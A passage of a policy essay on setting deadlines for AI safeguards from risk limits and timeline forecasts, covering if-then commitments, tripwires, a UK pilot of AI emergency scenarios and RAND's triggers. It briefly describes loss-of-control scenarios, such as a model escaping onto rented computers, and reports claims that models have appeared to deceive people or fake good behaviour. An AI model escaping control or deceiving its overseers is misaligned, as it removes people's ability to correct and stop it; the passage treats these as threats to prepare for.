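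A forecast supports only the first premise. Someone who accepts that premise but thinks hasty development would probably end in disaster for everyone should reject the fourth premise and the conclusion. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall separates the economic and military contest with China from the race toward superintelligence, which he describes as "humanity against time". He wants the United States to win the contest without causing a catastrophe in the race, and warns against confusing the two.

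Other proposals respond to the same prospect differently. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends tighter export controls on chip-making equipment to extend the American lead and give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends research into verifying how other countries use AI, and investment in resilience. A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leading developers use it to take more care, and a government that fears losing its lead may not let them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to general AI, however it develops. It recommends neither winning the race nor slowing it.

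Early forecasts make racing more tempting, but they don't imply that countries should race. An official who expects superintelligence in two years will rule out a treaty that depends on new chips in every data centre, since these could take eight years. Racing can start at once and needs nobody else's agreement, so it may be one of the few options left. Late forecasts can also be misused to justify racing. Forethought's researchers think China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead in 2045, and someone who feared that outcome could treat it as a reason to hurry while America is ahead. Before officials conclude that there is no time for an agreement, they should at least check the faster ways to verify one, such as secure add-ons for existing chips, which might take only a year.

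## How a threshold and a forecast together set a deadline

Even an add-on that takes only a year could be too late, depending on the forecast and on how much risk the officials will accept. In the opening example, the first official's memo had a limit on risk but no date, while the second's had dates but used a standard, "more likely than not," that didn't come from any limit on risk. A simple formula can turn a limit and a forecast into a deadline for the safeguards. The probabilities used to illustrate it here are invented.

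### From a limit to a date

Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive on some unknown date, and that planners aim to have safeguards against it working by a date R. They need four quantities:

- r, the highest total probability of catastrophe that society will tolerate
- h₁, the probability of catastrophe if the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready
- h₀, the probability of catastrophe if it arrives afterwards
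- F(R), the forecast probability that it arrives before R

The capability arrives either before R or after it, so the total risk is

F(R) × h₁ + (1 − F(R)) × h₀

This is the same as h₀ + F(R) × (h₁ − h₀), which is the risk that remains even if the safeguards are on time, plus the extra risk from being late. The plan stays within the limit if

F(R) ≤ (r − h₀) / (h₁ − h₀)

The right-hand side is the largest chance of being late that the planners can accept. The deadline is the date when the forecast probability reaches that level.

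Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if advanced AI arrives before the safeguards are ready (h₁) and 0.1% if it arrives after (h₀). If society tolerates a 10% risk overall, planners can accept a chance of (10 − 0.1) / (20 − 0.1), or about 50%, that AI arrives first. The safeguards are then due by the median date of the forecast. The table applies the formula to the distributions that Kokotajlo and Ord gave in March 2026.

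| Tolerated risk (r) | Affordable chance of being late | Deadline on Kokotajlo's forecast | Deadline on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2030 | 2038 |
| 2.1% | 10% | about 2027 | about 2029 |
| 1% | 4.5% | before 2027 | before 2029 |

A stricter limit brings the deadline forward. Here it also shrinks the disagreement between the two forecasters from eight years to two, because both give AI some chance of arriving very soon. (Someone who saw almost no chance before 2035 would still get a much later deadline.)

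Subtracting a safeguard's lead time from its deadline gives the latest date to start. DNA order screening has a lead time of four years. If society tolerates a 10% risk, the government should start by 2026 on Kokotajlo's forecast but could wait until 2034 on Ord's. If society tolerates only 2.1%, the government should have started by 2023 on Kokotajlo's forecast or by 2025 on Ord's. Both dates have passed, so at that threshold the choice of forecast no longer affects what the government should do about screening.

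The choice of forecast still matters for quicker safeguards. Under the stricter limit, a two-year project begun in March 2026 would be late on Kokotajlo's forecast and in time on Ord's. Ord's distribution allows about three times as long as Kokotajlo's from that date under both limits (twelve years against four, or three years against one). In a discussion of the August update by Lifland and colleagues, one of the forecasters argued that neither the ratio nor the difference is a good measure of disagreement. Medians of one day and ten days would justify much the same action despite the tenfold ratio, and a one-year gap matters more when the dates are near than when they are a decade away.

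The two columns also describe different events, because Ord's AI has to do more than Kokotajlo's to count as having arrived. Using the same h₁ for both events assumes they are equally dangerous. A planner should first decide which event the safeguards are meant for, then ask both forecasters about that event.

Kokotajlo's deadlines have moved since March. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, he and his colleagues gave top-expert AI a roughly 50% chance of arriving before 2028, so even a society that tolerates a 10% risk would need its safeguards by about the end of 2027.

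A deadline that close leaves time only for measures that are nearly ready. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes "anytime" safeguards, which developers can apply whenever they need them, from basic research that may take many years but could eventually make AI safer. Because the timeline is uncertain, the paper recommends that developers have an anytime approach ready in case AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks arrives before 2030.

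### When the forecast does not matter

If r is below h₀, no readiness date is early enough. With h₀ at 0.1%, a society that tolerates only 0.05% would exceed its limit even if the safeguards were ready today. It would need safeguards at least twice as good, or have to do without the capability. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is an extreme case. A risk of 0.1%, even spread over a century, comes to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a thousand times his limit. A better forecast would be of little use to people who share his view until somebody invents much better safeguards.

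If r is at least h₁, the limit requires no preparation. Someone who thinks unprepared arrival carries a 5% risk and who tolerates 10% can ignore the date. Safeguards may still be worth their cost, and a duty like Britain's ALARP would require the cheap ones.

Forecasts affect the decision only when r lies between h₀ and h₁, and they help little when r is near the bottom of that range. If society tolerates a 0.2% risk, the acceptable chance of being late is 0.5%, and no forecaster can reliably tell 0.5% from 2%. In the August update, one of Lifland's colleagues thought the group's model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, and lowered the figure to 60%. That 10-point correction was reasonable, given the factors missing from the model, but it was twenty times the acceptable 0.5% chance of being late.

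Planners should therefore settle r, at least roughly, before they pay for more forecasting. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* similarly argues that in forecasts of human extinction, the details of the distribution matter less than a policymaker's "risk appetite".

### Colbourn's 10% rule

In *AI Risk timelines* (2026), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, proposes a simpler rule. He would set the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligence at the date by which general AI is 10% likely, rather than the 50% date people usually quote. He argues that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI. He first proposed the rule in 2022, in *AGI x-risk timelines*, as a deadline for solving alignment. He thought then that the 10% date was about ten years away or less. In January 2026 he put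 it in 2026, or possibly 2027.

His rule is more cautious than planning for the median. But 10% is the probability that AI arrives by that date, and the total risk also depends on what happens if it arrives before safeguards are ready. The table shows the risk a society accepts if its safeguards are ready exactly on the 10% date, with h₀ still at 0.1%.

| Chance of catastrophe if AI arrives first (h₁) | Total risk accepted |
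|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 10.1% |

Choosing the 10% date therefore implicitly sets a risk threshold, and that threshold gets looser as the AI gets more dangerous. In 2022 Colbourn cited a survey of people working on AI risk in which the median estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI was 30%, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.1%. In 2026 he wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, or at the very least that the risk is uncomfortably high. Someone who took the claim that everyone dies literally and met the 10% date would be accepting a 10% chance of extinction. To keep the total risk at 2.1%, that person would have to be ready by the 2% date.

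Colbourn probably doesn't regard a 10% chance of extinction as acceptable. He wanted a headline figure that would make people hurry, and 10% is better for that than 50%. In 2022 he asked for a survey on the year in which general AI becomes 10% likely and how likely doom is if it arrives in that year. He later suggested asking the second question about every year. A planner could work out a deadline from those answers and a stated limit on risk.

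The objections in the replies to Colbourn mostly concern the two probabilities. One commenter, fergusq, pointed out that one of the forecasts behind the 10% figure defines "weak" general AI by four tests: a conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Somebody could train a single model to pass all four without making it good at anything else, and such a model would not be dangerous. Colbourn accepted that this might be possible but said nobody seemed to be doing it. He argued that real general AI would automate AI research and soon lead to superintelligence. The commenter replied that Colbourn should then forecast automated AI research directly.

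That reply is right, because F and h₁ have to refer to the same event. A forecast for a harmless milestone calls for a low h₁, and combining that forecast with the h₁ for superintelligence makes the deadline too early. Colbourn worried that by the time people could see whether AI had automated research, they might have passed the point of no return. But a forecast can guide a plan before anyone can check whether it came true.

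Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, thought that general AI had at most a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and at most a 10% chance of causing doom if it did. Multiplying these gives at most a 1% chance of doom from general AI arriving that year. He still considered AI risk among the most important problems to work on. Neither he nor Colbourn said how much risk would be acceptable, so they could have agreed on every forecast and still disagreed about the deadline.

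The replies to the 2022 post raised a problem with deadlines that depend on early dates. Colbourn claimed growing agreement on a 10% chance within ten years, but his main evidence was an estimate of more than 10% within fourteen years. A critic objected that this doesn't establish a 10% chance within ten, and a 2019 survey gave about 8% by 2032. Colbourn answered that such differences wouldn't change what he did. That is a fair answer when arguing for urgency, but it isn't much help to an engineer who needs to know whether a safeguard that takes twelve years is worth starting.

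*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's blog post, argues that even a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade justifies urgent research and precautions, since nobody can be confident of surviving it. With h₁ at 20%, being ready by the 1% date would mean accepting a total risk of 0.3%. But the post uses the 1% chance as a reason to start work, which is easier to defend than using it to set a date for finishing. One critic replied that the chance in any given decade is far below 1%. He added that even at 1%, AI safety is already well funded, and that researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist. If he is right about the research, spending more now won't bring R forward, so it can't help meet the deadline set by the formula.

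### Danger that comes in stages

The formula treats arrival as a single moment, but the danger may build up over months or years. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Each month's danger comes from operating the current model and from moving to a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

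Kokotajlo's forecast is for the end of that period. Safeguards that were ready exactly when the AI he forecasts arrived would miss all the danger that Gan counts. They would have to be ready three months earlier to cover the worst three-quarters of that danger, and 18 months earlier to cover all of it. If the planners instead count arrival from the start of the period, the formula is wrong in the opposite direction, because safeguards that are a year late count as useless even though most of the danger would still lie ahead.

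A longer gap between general AI and superintelligence would give planners more time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates a 25% chance that the gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty. Superintelligence here means AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if given laboratories and factories. If general AI has a 10% chance of arriving this year, these estimates imply about a 2.5% chance that it does and that superintelligence follows within two years. Planners could therefore set a later deadline for safeguards that only superintelligence makes necessary. They would need to do a separate calculation for each danger and keep the total risk within r.

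Safeguards also improve gradually. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the chance of a safe system starts near zero and rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that the risk from an arrival today is 20% and that research halves it at regular intervals. Suppose also that AI is equally likely to arrive in each year in which it hasn't arrived already. The total risk is then

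20% × halving time / (halving time + median wait)

If society tolerates a 10% risk, research has to halve the risk once per median wait, or every four years for a median like Kokotajlo's in March and every twelve years for one like Ord's. If it tolerates 2.1%, research has to halve the risk about every six months for the shorter median and every 17 months for the longer one. Planners then have a required pace of research instead of a deadline, and they can check each year whether they are keeping up.

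### When early AI goes with late safeguards

The formula also assumes that AI's arrival date is independent of when the safeguards are ready. Suppose AI will arrive in either three years or ten, and the safeguards will take either two years or five, with even odds in each case. The safeguards are late only if AI arrives in three years and they take five.

| How the two dates are related | Chance of being late | Total risk |
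|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25% | 5.1% |
| Early AI always goes with slow safeguards | 50% | 10.1% |
| Early AI always goes with quick safeguards | 0% | 0.1% |

All three rows use the same forecasts for AI and for the safeguards, yet the highest risk is about a hundred times the lowest. The second row could describe a race in which companies move staff from safety to building stronger models. The third could describe a world in which AI systems speed up safety research as much as everything else. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and separate forecasts of the two dates don't determine how likely AI is to arrive before the safeguards, so a planner should ask forecasters for that probability directly.

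Policy can link the dates too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. If governments could reliably hold AI back until the safeguards were ready, F(R) would be zero and only h₀ would remain. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out any deliberate slowdown. Planners can use them to estimate how late the safeguards would be without one, but a planner who expects a slowdown should use later dates.

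### Probabilities that nobody has measured

The choice of estimate for h₁ can move the deadline as much as the choice of forecaster. Gan cites medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers, 25% from a group of forecasters, and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. These are only rough values for h₁, because they cover different periods and some already allow for safeguards that might be ready in time. With a tolerated risk of 2.1%, the acceptable chance of being late is 41% using the 5% estimate and under 3% using the 75% estimate. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the deadline would be around 2029 in the first case and well before his 10% date in the second.

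The risk may also depend on when AI arrives. A reader of Ord's essay for Forethought argues that early arrival is riskier. If so, a single h₁ understates the danger in the years that matter most for a strict deadline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to treating h₀ and h₁ as fixed, but a planner can still use them as estimates for a particular set of safeguards and change them when the safeguards change.

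Better safeguards usually take longer. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Safeguards with an h₀ of 0.1% may therefore not be ready until long after the deadline. Suppose that thorough safeguards with that h₀ would be ready in January 2033, while rough ones that leave a 5% risk would be ready in January 2029. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033.

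| Plan | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Thorough safeguards only, from 2033 | 12.6% |
| Rough safeguards only, from 2029 | 9.2% |
| Rough safeguards from 2029, thorough ones from 2033 | 7.4% |

Only the rough safeguards meet a 10% limit, although the thorough ones are fifty times better once they exist. Developing both is best if the rough version doesn't delay the thorough one.

Gan shows what happens when planners don't know how fast safety research works. The model tests whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on how far development falls behind schedule. The second limit is meant to keep a rival from overtaking. In the main scenario, the final system without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving would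 take about 2.9 months, and the work would need at least 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus a permitted delay of a year.

The apparent slack in the schedule depends on a figure for the productivity of safety research that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If research is only half as productive, 17 months become 34, and no plan can keep both promises. The ceiling also allows a risk of about 5% a month across the whole industry. Even a plan that Gan designed to stay under it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe over the whole period if research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. A society that tolerated only 2.1% in total would need a much lower ceiling, and reaching it would take more halvings and more time.

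## Planning from observed capabilities instead of dates

The deadlines in the last section depended on a forecast, two probabilities of catastrophe and a guess about the speed of safety research, any of which can be badly wrong. Some planners try to avoid relying on these by working from what AI models can already do, which testers can observe. A government would then decide what has to happen once a model comes close to having the virus-making ability, without predicting when such a model will arrive or exactly how much risk it will bring.

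### Commitments with a trigger

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure once a model shows a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the idea. The "if" is a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a *tripwire*, and tests of how close a model is to it. The "then" is a set of protections. The developer also promises to delay releasing the model, or even developing it further, until the protections are ready.

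Karnofsky and METR worked on the idea in 2023, and the first companies published policies of this kind late that year. The news site Transformer also credits the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) suggests six abilities that could deserve such commitments.

The main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper resembles the cabinet's problem. Its tripwire is the ability to coach an attacker through making and releasing a chemical, biological or similar weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

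The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release such a model or even keep a copy of it.

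Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached this tripwire, because volunteers would have to build and release a weapon. The laboratory trials with novices described earlier come closest, if they use a harmless substitute. Testers can also have a human expert play the part of the AI in a chat, to learn which steps novices need help with. In 2024 most testers used a simpler method and asked models questions about chemistry and biology. These questions can identify models that are unlikely to be good advisers, but a model that answers well may still advise poorly, so simple tests become less useful as models improve. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the results did not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

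If-then commitments have a large advantage over plans based on dates because people can agree to them without agreeing on when, or whether, a capability will arrive. Someone who expects the capability next year can sign on expecting strict protections soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive can accept the same commitment and expect to pay only for some tests.

People can still disagree about whether a trigger has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a promise that people might have made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour. It argues that models have now done or nearly done all of this, so companies should pause. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody made that promise and the trigger was chosen with hindsight. But it's a reasonable warning that people get used to a capability as it approaches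 and then find it less alarming than they had expected.

A company's commitment also covers only its own measures. If a model escaped onto rented computers, its developer could not order the owners to switch them off. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such policies do not specify the government's role, including who would check whether a threshold had been crossed and who could compel a response.

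### Planning when nobody agrees on the odds

*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which experts can't agree on the probabilities, or on the model that should produce them. Mengesha and colleagues say governments mostly plan for AI by prediction, ranking threats by likelihood and impact and then preparing for those at the top. The alternative is to choose measures that do reasonably well in many futures, agree on signs to watch for, and revise the plan when one of them appears. American defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood engineers have worked this way. An engineer who can't predict the sea level in 2100 might build a dyke with a base wide enough for a higher wall, and add the wall when the sea passes an agreed mark.

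Suppose a government can afford only one of the three safeguards from the opening example. The table gives invented net benefits, in millions of pounds, for three possible futures.

| Safeguard | Dangerous model in two years | In ten years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 300 | 150 | −20 |
| DNA order screening | 100 | 300 | 80 |
| Vaccine plant | 50 | 400 | 50 |

A planner who knew the odds could calculate an average for each row. Without the odds, a planner can compare how far each safeguard might fall short of the best choice. Identity checks could fall £250 million short if the model arrives in ten years, and the vaccine plant could fall short by the same amount if the model arrives in two. Screening never falls more than £200 million short, so a cautious planner would choose it, even though it is the best choice only if the model never arrives.

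This method still requires judgment about which futures are likely. If the planner removes the middle column, identity checks fall short by at most £100 million and become the better choice. Choosing which futures to list therefore partly replaces assigning them probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the US government's list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorism.

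### What the British risk assessment leaves out

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials think less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues object that advanced AI creates just this sort of new and highly uncertain danger. The national risk register also classifies AI as a chronic risk, a pressure that builds slowly, rather than as a possible emergency.

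The likelihood rule should exclude few dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, which is 300 times the rule's minimum. Officials would leave out an equally likely AI danger only if they distrusted the estimate or had none. The two-year rule does more damage. DNA order screening takes four years, so a danger that enters the assessment two years before it arrives enters too late for screening.

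Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms can pass on, and the preparations had not allowed for that. Mengesha and colleagues blame this gap for an ineffective response. Reviewers of the assessment later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks affect one another. The planners had the general type of disaster right, but how useful their preparations were depended on details that a ranking by likelihood doesn't include.

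Britain now also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which tests whether the government could respond to an emergency. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, but it has no set of AI scenarios to test them against.

### A pilot for AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues set out to supply those scenarios in August 2026. They chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions.

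| Threat | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Do only a few actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Are they authorised to use AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Are they authorised? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
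| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions have eight possible sets of answers, so the four classes give 32 combinations. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each one, and took the more severe if several did. It wanted variety and ignored likelihood. (The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations must be empty.)

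The team then listed 65 things a government might need to do. Each pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. For every scenario, a rater answers three more yes-or-no questions about each capability:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores, from one to three, how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would do to others.

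In the earlier scenario, a model escapes onto rented computers. A rater assessing the power to order those computers shut down might say that the scenario calls for this power, that a government couldn't improvise it without the necessary law, and that the response would fail without it. The rater might give the power three for effectiveness, and two for harm because other customers would lose their service.

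A government can then apply whichever rule suits its aims. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

| Rule | What a capability needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The scenario calls for it, it helps at least partly, and it does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
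| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in the most severe scenarios |

The shutdown power in the example passes the first, second and fourth rules. It fails the third because of the harm to other customers.

### What thirteen ratings can show

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Its members did the rating themselves and rated no capability more than twice. Expert raters would have to make thousands of judgments to fill the whole grid.

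The team judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do some of the work. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the response would succeed only 28% of the time.

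Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to start on them before it has settled how much risk to accept. The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because the decisive-only and do-no-harm rules are stricter versions of no-regret and so tend to favour the same capabilities. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a model in use passed in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A government that mainly wants to stop a crisis outright would therefore have different priorities from one that wants to help somewhat in most crises.

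The pilot collected too few ratings to establish a ranking, and the researchers say they consider theirs tentative. It does show that a small team can build the grid and that the results raise useful questions. Two of the team's recommendations are easy enough to follow without better data. Governments should name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis and check their working contacts with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials built such networks only after the emergency had begun.

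The method assumes a generally competent government, so it can't show what Britain or any other country lacks. It also deliberately leaves out triggers, so a minister could learn from it that a shutdown power has to exist in advance, but not when to start drafting the law.

### RAND's triggers in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in early 2026, propose two triggers for a government to revise any plan that assumes general AI will arrive late. One is that AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

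The first has probably been met for some projects. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that this task length is growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around December 2026. METR (2026) tested a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

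Models have done less well on projects that depend on judgment. In June METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI met Epoch's standard for employees. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. A government that had adopted RAND's first trigger would have to decide which kind of project the trigger covered.

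Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the second trigger has been met. The closest public evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Even an exact figure wouldn't give the share of research that AI has automated, because the pace would double if AI did half the work instantly or if it helped people do all of it twice as fast without automating any. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which leaves open whether it could automate half.

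RAND also lists five areas to monitor, and its description of two of them is already out of date. Early in 2026, models were well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to perform complex operations in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. Models have since come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath and broken into real computer systems during tests. Since RAND's triggers only call for a reassessment, which takes little effort, a government should do one now without waiting for proof that either trigger has been met.

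Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such signs as automatic "trip wires". AI had already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

Anthropic's early warning threshold was a doubling in the pace of progress, and whether the company had crossed it was disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company privately reported a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Under an automatic rule, a difference of 0.03 in a very rough estimate would have decided whether the company had to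 act. Such disputes will probably become more common, because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports.

### The case for resilience

A planner could rely less on triggers by making society harder to damage. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week is better protected against a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carries it out and whether it comes in 2027 or 2040.

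Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a defence that depends on every developer controlling every model will sometimes fail, so society also needs protections that work after a failure. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, which would leave some time to build these protections. They also want better alignment, as one defence among many.

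In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) show why that time may be shorter than it seems. They warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. An electricity company that relies on an AI system for a vital job has a new way to fail, even if nobody attacks it.

The argument for resilience is strong for attacks that resemble familiar ones but weaker for loss of control, where Mengesha and colleagues found in their pilot that existing institutions would help much less. The argument also has a problem, because organisations that change slowly will be slow to become resilient too. Hospitals, power companies and ministries may need years, which is a reason to begin before any trigger fires.

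### When the trigger comes too late

Suppose a government promises to introduce DNA order screening as soon as testers find a model that can guide a novice through making a virus. Screening takes four years to set up, so people would be exposed for that long after the testers' finding. Any safeguard that takes time to set up has this problem if work on it starts only when the danger appears.

MacAskill (2025) similarly argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after general AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Institutions are slow even in an emergency. American regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

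Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that the developer must hold the model back until the safeguards are ready. That answers the objection if every developer complies. But the Carnegie Endowment paper itself suggests that early voluntary commitments could have an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to build a better model. A government can't count on four years of restraint from companies it doesn't control.

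The other reply is to set the trigger early. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that protections become required when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. The faster AI improves, the larger the buffer must be. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month. The table shows where the trigger must be for the safeguard to be ready in time. It uses roughly the growth rates that *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives for the period before 2024 and for the recent one.

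| Safeguard and lead time | Trigger if task length triples each year | Trigger if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, 1 year | 53 hours | 16 hours |
| DNA order screening, 4 years | 2 hours | 1 minute |

Choosing a trigger therefore requires a forecast of progress over the safeguard's lead time. If officials expected task length to triple each year, they would start work on screening when models could complete two-hour tasks. If task length then grew tenfold each year, they would get less than two years' warning, and screening would be more than two years late. If they planned for the faster trend instead, the trigger would be so low that models passed it long ago, and the commitment would mean starting work immediately.

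Forecasting one year of progress is easier than forecasting the date of general AI, but forecasters get this wrong too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a median forecast that models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached about half the median within the first months of the year. The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A buffer that gave a year's warning at one point on the scale might give much more or much less at another.

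Officials must also decide how sure they want to be that the trigger is early enough. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that task length will triple in the coming year and a 20% chance that it will grow tenfold. If they start identity checks at 53 hours, the checks have a 20% chance of being about six months late. If they start at 16 hours, the checks will be ready in time in either case, but probably more than a year before anyone needs them. Using the last section's probabilities of catastrophe, 20% if the safeguards are late and 0.1% if they are on time, starting at 53 hours carries a total risk of about 4.1%. That would be acceptable to a society that tolerates a 10% risk, but not to one that tolerates only 2.1%.

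Defining the dangerous capability involves a similar judgment. In Karnofsky's example, the tripwire is a more than 10% chance that a novice with AI help succeeds. In the earlier worked example, groups made one attempt every two years, and 1% of attempts succeeded without AI. Under the same tripwire, a model that raised this success rate to just under 10% would need no extra protection, although it would add nearly 0.045 successful attacks a year. That is about 45 times the limit of 0.001. A tripwire based on that limit would be 1.2%.

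## What gives way when safety work is late

A trigger set in good time doesn't help if the safeguard takes longer to build than planned. Suppose the virus-making model from the opening example arrives in year five, but DNA order screening, which should have taken four years, takes six. With identity checks already running, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would be 1 in 2,000, five times the first official's limit.

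She would hold the model back for a year, as engineers keep a bridge closed until it passes its load test. The country would go without the model's benefits, such as help finding new drugs, and the developer would lose a year of sales. The second official took the arrival date as given, like that of an Olympic stadium that must open for the ceremony even if it is unfinished, so he would accept a year at a risk of 1 in 2,000 while the screening was completed.

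When safety work is late, a company must either postpone its planned date to meet a fixed risk threshold or accept more risk to keep the date. A company under pressure can also loosen the threshold, which lets it keep the date and still say that it met its own standard.

### Who can choose the date

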